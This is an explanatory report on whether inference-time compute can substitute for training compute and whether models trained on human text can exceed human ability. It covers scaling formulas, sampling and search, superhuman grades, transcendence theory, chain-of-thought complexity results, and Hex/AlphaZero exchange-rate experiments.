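# Inference-time compute in language models: can it replace training compute, and can it take a model trained on human data beyond human ability?

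## Training compute, inference compute and what counts as superhuman

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a language model uses while it works on a task. Training compute is the computation its developer used to build it. For most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by using more training compute. More recently, they have also made large gains by letting finished models work longer on each problem and training them to use that time well, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts. This raises the questions of how far inference-time compute can replace training compute, and whether a model that learned from human writing can, by working longer, surpass the abilities of the people who wrote it.

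### What a language model computes, and what it costs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a vast body of mostly human text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The algorithm does this by lowering the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that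 this loss falls smoothly as models grow. When data and training time were not the bottleneck, each doubling of the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%.

The same paper is the usual source for two cost formulas. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with *N* parameters costs about 2*N* operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6*N* per training token. With *D* training tokens, and *T* tokens processed in answering:

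training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

inference compute ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*

Many recent models run only part of the network for each token. For these models, *N* counts only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses this convention to estimate the training compute of open models.

Two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026 are an example. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller one, Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, while the larger one, Pro, has 49 billion and was trained on 33 trillion. Pre-training took about 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for Flash and about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for Pro, nearly four times as many. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations on Flash and 9.8 × 10¹⁴ on Pro, so Flash can write almost 38,000 tokens with the compute Pro uses for 10,000. Pre-training Flash took as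 many operations as about ten billion such answers. A popular model gives a great many answers, though, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, notes that a model's lifetime inference often takes far more compute than its training.

Both formulas are rough. The training formula, applied to pre-training data, leaves out the further training that follows. The inference formula leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones, and this compute grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts ran to 1,024 tokens. By their estimate, it stays small only while the network's width is well above a twelfth of the text's length, which at 120,000 tokens means a width well above 10,000. Attention therefore adds substantial compute in long reasoning, which is why DeepSeek rebuilt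 the attention mechanism for its V4 models.

### Ways to spend compute on an answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write more before it answers. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and the model uses each token in it to generate the tokens that follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle as an example: something dark in the morning light lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered at once said "sugar cube", while one with a chain of thought listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the riddle, and chose the coffee bean.

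Repeated sampling draws several answers to the same question and picks one, for instance by majority vote. Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. The answers can differ because the software picks tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes 69–31, and close to zero, the software picks the more likely token almost every time.

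In search, a program extends several partial answers, scores them, and uses its remaining compute on the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known method from games, keeps a running estimate of how good each branch is and divides compute between strong branches and those it has explored little. Finally, a developer can run several agents, either copies of one model or different models, that propose answers and then criticise and revise one another's. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) treats this as a form of test-time scaling too.

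These methods differ in waiting time as well as compute. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, therefore count total tokens and sequential tokens separately. Ten answers of 5,000 tokens each, generated in parallel, use 50,000 tokens in total, but the user waits only as long as it takes to generate 5,000. A single chain of thought of 50,000 tokens uses about as much compute by the 2*N* rule but takes ten times as long.

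Sampling and search both need a verifier to choose among candidate answers. A verifier is anything that judges a candidate, such as a unit test for a program, a checker for formal proofs, or another language model. A verifier that is itself a trained model may score whole solutions or single steps; *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls these two designs outcome and process reward models. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues show how much the choice of verifier can matter. They had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, which makes 500 pairs of model and task. When each model judged its own three programs, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. When the researchers instead chose the program that passed the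 most public test examples, 453 were correct, using the same candidates. Some of the gap arose because the judging stage often returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions. Yang and colleagues express the chance of a correct submission as the chance that at least one candidate is correct, multiplied by the chance of picking a correct one when there is one.

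Developers can also use a verifier in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method mainly for mathematics and code. A model trained this way no longer purely imitates human text, because its training also rewarded correct answers.

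### Why imitation looks like a ceiling, and search does not

Pre-training teaches a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose seven in ten texts on some question give the same wrong answer, and nothing in the surrounding words distinguishes the good sources from the bad. The model with the lowest possible loss then gives the wrong answer a probability of 70 per cent, and better training brings a model closer to that figure. On this view, a model's world model, meaning the picture of the world its predictions imply, can at best be an accurate copy of ours.

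In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks, because new theorems and technologies are not in existing human data.

Epoch AI repeated and extended earlier experiments on the board game Hex with programs built like DeepMind's AlphaZero. It found that a trained network plays better, without further training, when it searches more positions per move. A language model that writes a long chain of thought appears to do something similar. If the similarity holds, longer reasoning should let it surpass the people it learned from.

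The comparison between search in Hex and a chain of thought holds only as far as the results can be checked. In Hex, the rules determine who has won. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and tests can check a program, though less completely. Questions about history or economics often have no such check, so the model has to assess its own chain of thought, despite any errors it learned from its training data. A longer chain of thought might still be useful, because human text contains contradictions to find and premises whose consequences nobody has drawn. Whether it helps in practice has to be tested by experiment.

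### Four grades of superhuman

"Superhuman" can mean several things, and some are much easier to reach than others. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four grades. Let *a* be the correct answer to a question, *c* the computer's answer and *hᵢ* the answer of person *i*, out of *m* people. E stands for the average over a set of questions, which may be all questions or only those of some field. In every grade the computer's average squared error, E[(*a* − *c*)²], must be no larger than a human benchmark. Cunningham's printed formulas contain two slips, a sum over *m* people divided by *n* and a minimum taken before squaring. Put right, the benchmarks are these:

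| Grade | The computer does at least as well as | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person | (1/*m*) Σᵢ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] |
| Medium | the average of everyone's answers | E[(*a* − (1/*m*) Σᵢ *hᵢ*)²] |
| Strong | the best single person | minᵢ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] |
| Super-strong | the best person on each question | E[minᵢ (*a* − *hᵢ*)²] |

Suppose Ann and Ben each answer two questions, and the correct answer to both is 10. Ann answers 10 and 16, and Ben answers 14 and 10. Ann's average squared error is 18 and Ben's is 8. The weak benchmark is the average of these two errors, 13, and the strong benchmark is the lower one, 8. Averaging their answers to each question gives 12 and 13, with an average squared error of 6.5, which is the medium benchmark. The super-strong benchmark is zero, because one of them was exactly right on each question.

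The medium grade is harder than the strong one only because of these particular numbers. If Ben had answered both questions correctly, the strong benchmark would drop to zero, but Ann's mistake would still make the average wrong. Cunningham therefore does not rank the two. The super-strong benchmark depends heavily on the number of people counted, because in a large enough group someone will get close to the right answer by luck.

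Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach every grade except the super-strong, and describes five mechanisms, including averaging out noise and combining the knowledge of specialists. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it transcendence when a model outperforms the sources of its training data. If those sources are individual experts, this is Cunningham's strong grade.

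Squared error suits numerical answers, so the grades have to be restated for other tasks. In a game, a system meets the strong grade if its rating is higher than the best human player's. In mathematics, a system that proves something people had tried and failed to prove meets the super-strong grade for that problem, but the proof doesn't show how well the system does in the rest of the field. On some tasks, no system could show itself superhuman. If a test's answer key consists of human judgements, as in many tests of reading comprehension or image labelling, any answer that differs from those judgements counts as an error, even if it is correct. Later sections include the grade that their evidence supports.

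### Replacing training, raising the ceiling, exceeding people

Discussions of inference compute often mix claims that need different evidence. The claim that inference can replace training has to be tested at equal performance. The useful figure is an exchange rate: how many times more inference compute is needed to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Improvement with more inference compute is not enough to show that it can replace training. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the small model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent on competition mathematics when it could spend up to four times the budget of a single answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 per cent with a single answer and cost 10 cents a problem, compared with 18 cents for the small model.

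Inference compute can also replace training compute on one kind of task but not on another. DeepSeek (2026) offers its V4 models in three modes, from an immediate answer to extended reasoning. The smaller model, Flash, had about a quarter of Pro's pre-training compute. On problems from a 2026 mathematics tournament, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 94.8 per cent for Flash at its longest setting, against 94.0 for Pro at the middle setting and 95.2 at the longest. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, Flash reached only 34.1 per cent at its longest setting, while Pro reached 45.0 answering immediately. Longer reasoning made up for Flash's lower training compute in mathematics, but it could not supply facts that Flash had never stored.

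Raising the ceiling is a different claim, that even the best-trained model available does better when it computes for longer. Pro scored 0.4 per cent on Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, when it answered immediately, and 38.3 per cent at its longest setting. DeepSeek had no larger V4 model that could have closed that gap. Training accounts for part of the gain, though, because the company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length.

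None of this compares a model with people, which has to be done separately. A small model may catch up with a large one while both remain well below a competent person. A machine may also exceed people without any learning, as Cunningham observes mechanical calculators did at arithmetic in the seventeenth century. Whether a model counts as superhuman depends on which grade of superhuman is meant. At its longest setting, Pro's rating on the programming contest site Codeforces would have placed it 23rd among the human competitors. That is far above the average contestant, but 22 people would have ranked higher, so it does not reach the strong grade.

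## How a model trained on human text could exceed its sources, in theory

A language model could outperform the people who wrote its training data by combining their knowledge so well that its immediate answers are better than theirs, or by reasoning further from what they wrote to conclusions that none of them reached. Extra inference compute matters mostly for the second.

### Five mechanisms

Most of the five mechanisms Cunningham describes involve combination. The simplest is averaging out noise. Different people answer the same question differently, and so does one person on different days. A model that always gives the average answer doesn't vary in this way. Its squared error is never larger than the average of people's squared errors, so it reaches the weak grade and, by definition, the medium one. It also reaches the strong grade if people's errors cancel well enough.

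Specialization works because people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. No single person has that range, so such a model could reach the strong grade. But even a model that chose the best specialist for every question would only equal the super-strong benchmark. Predicting the typical answer can also make a model worse than the average person on topics where the worst-informed people write the most, as may be true of conspiracy theories.

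Cunningham argues that a model needs one of the other three mechanisms to reach the super-strong grade. Interpolation combines facts that no one person has all of. A machine with three switches illustrates Cunningham's algebraic version of this. Each switch adds an unknown amount to a reading when it is up and subtracts the same amount when it is down. Two observers both see a reading of 8 with every switch up. One also sees 4 with only the second switch down, so lowering that switch reduces the reading by 4. The other also sees 6 with only the third switch down, so lowering that one reduces it by 2. Neither observer can tell what the reading will be with the second and third switches both down, but a model trained on both records has enough information to work it out: 8 − 4 − 2 = 2. This depends on the observers recording only what they saw. Cunningham conjectures that if both also wrote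 down guesses for every other setting, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each observer on the settings that observer had seen.

Priors are the assumptions a learner uses to extend its data to new cases. A model with better priors than ours might pick up a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham suggests that its answers would then depend on how people worded the question. The model would answer as a person would if asked where Venus will be on a given date, but it might give the true position if asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

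Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their judgements but cannot state. Many people can recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one. A program that accurately predicts such judgements can search for the text that people would rate highest. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries written by a model trained on human ratings to summaries written by humans 70 per cent of the time, but adds that the human writers may have had a different goal.

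In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case where better priors had let a language model outperform people, and had found no clear-cut question that a model could answer but no person could. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) still judged that models trained on human judgement rarely go beyond human expertise, and linked recent AI discoveries to training against real-world results. The argument that imitation alone can reach the super-strong grade is therefore mostly theoretical.

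### The limit on a perfect imitator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model that combines its sources beats the best of them. They assume *k* experts, where expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). For each question in the training data, chance decides which expert answers. A model with unlimited data and the lowest possible loss then learns the average of the experts' probabilities:

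*f̂*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*)

A reward function scores every answer, and *R*(*f*) is the average reward that *f* earns on a set of test questions. Transcendence means that the model earns more than the best expert:

*R*(*f̂*) > maxᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*)

Proposition 1 rules this out for a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1. Such a model in effect picks an expert at random for each question and answers as that expert would. Average reward is linear in the probabilities, so the model earns exactly the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

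*R*(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*)

Lowering the temperature towards zero changes the result, because always choosing the most likely answer amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Transcendence occurs at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if this vote gets a higher reward than the best expert (Proposition 2).

The other two propositions describe cases in which it does. In Proposition 3, a single expert sometimes gives the best answer and otherwise picks at random. Suppose there are four possible answers and the expert guesses half the time. The expert then gives the right answer 62.5 per cent of the time and each wrong one 12.5 per cent of the time. A model that learns these probabilities and samples at a low enough temperature will almost always choose the right answer, so it outperforms the expert.

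Proposition 4 considers specialists who are perfect in their own field and guess everywhere else. Suppose there are ten fields of equal size, one specialist for each, and again four possible answers. Every specialist is right 32.5 per cent of the time overall. In each field, the average of their probabilities is 32.5 per cent for the right answer and 22.5 per cent for each wrong one, because one specialist knows the answer and nine guess. At temperature 1 the model samples from this average, so it is no better than any specialist. At temperature 0.1 it is right 93 per cent of the time, and at temperatures close to zero it is almost always right.

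These results assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In real text, people choose what to write about. Abreu and colleagues drop the assumption and show that, with two experts, transcendence requires that, on average, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to have written about it. This formalizes Cunningham's specialization, and it can produce transcendence even at temperature 1.

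Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, where every player has a rating. Each network was trained on the games of players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, the ratings or a view of the board. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

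At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third network did not exceed its sources. For the weakest data set, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on the average move, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that a vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

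Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the stronger groups' moves varied less. They hypothesize that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The whole 1500 group would then lack something that players rated 2000 have, and a vote within the group could not supply it. The failure could also reflect a limit of the networks, which were all the same size and played without seeing the board. Both successful networks ended near 1500, which may be about as well as such a network can play. These two reached the strong grade only relative to the players in their data. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

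### Independent and shared mistakes

A calculation shows why it matters so much whether people's mistakes are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If a common misconception pulls people towards the wrong answer, so that each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of 11 is then right about 25 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 per cent.

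A majority vote can raise the overall score while lowering accuracy on some topics. Suppose people are 60 per cent reliable on eight topics out of ten and 40 per cent reliable on the other two. One person scores 56 per cent on average, and a vote of 101 people scores 79 per cent, but accuracy on the two difficult topics falls from 40 per cent to 2 per cent. Voting removes mistakes that people make independently but reinforces the ones they share. Taking a majority vote over repeated samples from one model has the same weakness, because more samples only make the model's most likely answer more certain to win, even when it is wrong.

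With more than two possible answers, independent mistakes do even less harm, because they tend to be spread across different wrong answers. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert had 20 per cent of the facts right and a random error in place of each of the others. With 100 experts, the model still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The right answer needed more support than any single wrong one, but not a majority.

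Abreu and colleagues note that in practice, people outside a field often share misconceptions about it. They therefore ran a second experiment that divided the facts into 5,000 fields, let each expert know only 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts, and varied how closely the experts kept to the fields they knew. Accuracy rose as the experts wrote less about fields they did not know, and became nearly perfect with enough experts. So a model can avoid a popular misconception if informed people write about the subject more than others do. Neither voting nor specialization helps if the specialists share the misconception.

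### Predicting text can demand more than writing it

Another argument, separate from combining different writers' abilities, is that the training task has no human ceiling, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who writes a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, can choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that sees the product first has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, to predict a news report, a model has to anticipate an event that the reporter only had to describe. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting exactly which mistake someone will make takes an understanding of both the subject and the person. In all these cases, a predictor more capable than the writer would have a lower loss, so training still rewards improvement after the model has reached the writer's level.

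*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of this argument that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave in 2019. To predict the name of the murderer in a detective story, a model must work out the crime from the clues, even though the author may have picked the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards.

They also tested the idea on artificial data. In one experiment, a program generated sequences of symbols, using a table of probabilities to choose each next symbol. The network's input was the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. It learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far, and its loss fell to the theoretical minimum. The program never estimated anything, so the network had learned a method that the process it was imitating did not use.

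One reply to this argument is that the lowest possible loss is a property of the task and doesn't show what a trained network will learn. If a passage is hard enough, a network of realistic size may memorise it or fail to predict it, and lower its loss on the many easier passages instead. Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues supports this reply. They applied a simple rule to a row of bits, hid some of the starting bits and trained a network to predict the result. The compute needed to reach the minimum loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if the network had to try every combination. This suggests that networks learn to reverse a process when there is a way to do it with little compute, and that otherwise the compute they need soon becomes impractical.

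A network that could predict every human mistake would still reproduce those mistakes when it continued a human text. Its ability might not appear in its answers without further training or a prompt for expert answers.

### What a chain of thought can compute

Language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can relate all the tokens to each other at once, but the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before it writes each token, however long the text is. A chain of thought removes this limit because the model reads each token it has written as new input and runs all its layers again.

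Some problems seem to need many successive steps. One example is working out the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Someone who follows the instructions one at a time only has to remember the current order, but the task is much harder if they must find the final order in a fixed number of steps, however long the list is.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, makes this precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, when the number of components grows no faster than some power of the input length. Their components compute AND, OR, NOT and majority. The class P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*,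 built on earlier proofs that a transformer without a chain of thought stays within TC⁰, and worked out how much chains of different lengths add:

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as following the cups |
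| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results in the table assume a somewhat idealised transformer. They also prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe connecting such theorems with the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

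Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, with numbers from a finite set. A transformer of fixed depth can answer these problems directly only if its size grows faster than any power of the problem's length. If it writes out the steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, at any length. Feng and colleagues explain the difference by effective depth, which grows with each token the model writes and reads back. They also trained transformers on these two tasks and two others. Direct answers were mostly less than 60 per cent accurate, while models that had seen enough worked examples learned to solve the problems step by step, including some longer than those in training.

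The negative half of these theorems depends on a conjecture. Feng and colleagues assume that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which contains the cup problem. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has even proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026. If TC⁰ and P turned out to be equal, a chain of thought might not be necessary for any of these problems.

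*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what any given trained transformer can do, rather than what some transformer could do. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. The paper proves that a model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however the model was trained, if its chain of thought has been replaced with filler or anything else that does not depend on what the chain contained.

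They tested this on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements. According to earlier work, the ceiling for this version is no better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote down the arrangement after every step solved lists of up to 128 steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. The researchers also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. The drops show that these models relied on the content of their chains, but not that every model would have to, because the ceiling for these mathematics problems is unknown.

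If the conjecture is true, the theorems limit how far training compute can replace inference compute. On a task with a low ceiling, no amount of training compute lets a network of fixed depth answer without a chain of thought once the inputs are long enough. Adding layers raises the input length at which direct answers fail, so a deep network may need no chain for short inputs. The theorems do not show how much training compute would replace a given amount of inference compute on ordinary tasks, where input length is limited and approximate answers often suffice.

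### Derivation and observation

The theorems concern what a model can compute from its input, and do not imply that it can find out something that neither its input nor its weights contain. Under the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. If a coin landed heads in 1750 and the result left no trace in any record, a model that reasons about it for a million tokens will still be left with 50–50 odds.

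Reasoning can be useful even when, by the same result, it adds no information in the mathematical sense. A number's prime factors, for example, follow from the number, but factoring a large number can take enormous effort, and the factors are useful to anyone who could not have calculated them. Finzi and colleagues argue that the classical theory misses this because it assumes observers with unlimited computing power. For observers with limited power, computation can create usable information, as when mathematicians derive theorems from axioms they already had. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that such an observer can learn from data.

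Abreu and colleagues tested a simple form of derivation, using questions that each required combining two facts, where no single simulated expert knew both. Their one-billion-parameter model had learned nearly all the individual facts, and they trained it on 80,000 examples of two-step facts, each from within a single expert's field. When it had to answer directly, it got 34 per cent of the new questions right, against 20 per cent for simple shortcuts based on which names occur together. With a chain of thought, it got more than 60 per cent right, because it could write down the intermediate name and then recall a fact about that name, using one fact at a time.

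How far such derivation goes depends on the subject. Cunningham argues that thinking harder helps when the world has a low-dimensional structure, meaning that a few quantities determine many facts. For example, a handful of observations and the law of gravity fix a planet's position for centuries ahead, so a model that has both can calculate positions nobody ever recorded. Telephone numbers lack this structure, so knowing a thousand of them barely helps to predict the next. For factual questions in general, Cunningham expects a model to stop improving once it has gathered the relevant documented facts and drawn the inferences they allow, unless it gets new facts. But some fields that seemed to lack such structure turned out to have it, so it is hard to know in advance where that limit is.

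Derivation also depends on the quality of its premises and steps. If each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and one error ruins the result, the chain succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. A false premise shared by all the sources carries over into the conclusion. Reasoning can sometimes expose a false premise, because false beliefs tend to conflict with true ones. Suppose a model's training texts state that an architect died in 1870, that the architect's bridge opened in 1890, and that the architect spoke at the opening. A model that compares these claims can infer that at least one is false. To work out which, it needs evidence beyond logic, such as which claim rests on an original document and which on later retellings.

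Outside checks, such as running a proof checker or testing a program, also supply new evidence, because their results were not in the training text. Answering a question about cells or economies may require waiting for an experiment, unless the subject has enough structure for existing data to settle the question.

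## Experiments with search in games

Board games allow the cleanest measurements of how far inference compute can replace training compute. A researcher can train a network for any length of time, let it examine any number of positions before each move, and have the resulting programs play each other. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. If two players have ratings *A* and *B*, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

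1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A rating lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 points means about 91 per cent. Only differences between ratings matter, so ratings from two experiments are comparable only if the experiments share a reference player.

### How tree search chooses a move

Most of these experiments use Monte Carlo tree search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version in AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Its neural network takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value, which estimates who will win. The program then builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating three steps:

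1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers, the average value found so far after that move and a bonus for moves it has explored little.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once.
3. **Backup.** It adds the new value to the average of every move on the path it took.

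The bonus for a move is

*c* × prior × √(visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + visits to this move)

where the constant *c* sets how widely the program explores. Suppose the program has made 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 60 per cent, 80 visits and an average value of 0.50, while move B has a prior of 20 per cent, 10 visits and an average of 0.45. With *c* = 1, the bonus is 0.07 for A and 0.18 for B. B has the higher total, 0.63 against 0.57, so the program tries B next even though it looks worse so far. If B keeps returning low values, its bonus shrinks and the program goes back to A.

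One pass through the three steps is called a simulation. After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move it visited most. Each simulation runs the network about once, so inference compute grows in proportion to the number of simulations.

### Training a network on its own searches

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and saw no human games. It played against itself, using 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For each position, it stored the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual winner, *z*. The training algorithm then adjusted the network's move probabilities *p* and value *v* to reduce

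(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term brings the value closer to the actual result. The second brings the network's immediate choice of move closer to the choice it reached by searching. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so copying the search improves the network, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Researchers have since used similar loops to train language models on their own successful reasoning.

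After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduces AlphaZero, which extends the method to other board games.

AlphaZero programs spend most of their training compute on search. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs that ran the network about 2,000 times to generate games for every backward pass that adjusted the weights. Comparing training with search in these programs therefore means comparing search done before the game, whose results the network has learned, with search done during the game.

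### Exchange rates in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training compute and inference-time compute trade off. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The game gets harder as the board gets larger. On boards up to 9×9, a program called MoHex plays perfectly, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure every network against it.

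Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having them play about 700 million games. In the range between random and perfect play, the best attainable rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, whatever the size of the board. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

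At 500 points per factor of ten, a program with twice its opponent's training compute leads by 150 points and should score about 70 per cent. Jones rounds this to two wins in three and compares it with a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning. Hex might work in a similar way, with each program choosing from a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, though Jones says the similarity could be a coincidence.

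All these programs searched 64 positions per move, in training and in play. Jones then took snapshots from training on the 9×9 board and varied their search during play from 1 position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about 15 times less inference compute at the same rating, until the search was down to a single position.

This surprised Jones, who had thought compute during play was much cheaper than training compute. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that could come up. Most of what a network learns in training is therefore irrelevant to any one move.

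This difference is large in absolute terms. One network that can learn perfect play on the 9×9 board needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position. Raising its training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations takes an extra 9 × 10¹⁶. If that allows the program to search 32 positions instead of 480, it saves about 2.2 × 10⁸ operations per move, so the program must play about 400 million moves to recover the extra training compute. Extra training therefore reduces total compute for a program that plays constantly, but for a single game it takes far less compute to search more.

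In its replication, Epoch AI found that the rate at which search can replace training compute depends on how well the program already plays. As either training compute or search increased, ratings rose slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near perfect play. The rates below are Epoch AI's results converted to Jones's unit.

| Level of play | Extra inference compute that makes up for a tenfold cut in training |
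|---|---|
| Jones, 9×9 board | About 15 times |
| Epoch AI, weak play | About 40 times |
| Epoch AI, strong play | About 5 times |
| Epoch AI, perfect play | No amount |

Search was a good substitute for training only in strong programs. Above −500 Elo, a larger network could not improve play further without more search. Perfect play required a minimum of both training and search, so at that level extra search could no longer make up for less training. At most, search could make up for a roughly 40-fold reduction in training compute.

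Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, in which players rotate a quarter of the board each turn and try to line up five tokens. In both games, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 220 points, less than half the gain in Hex. They suggest that the games or the shape of the networks could explain the difference. They did not vary the amount of search during play, so their results don't show how much training compute search can replace.

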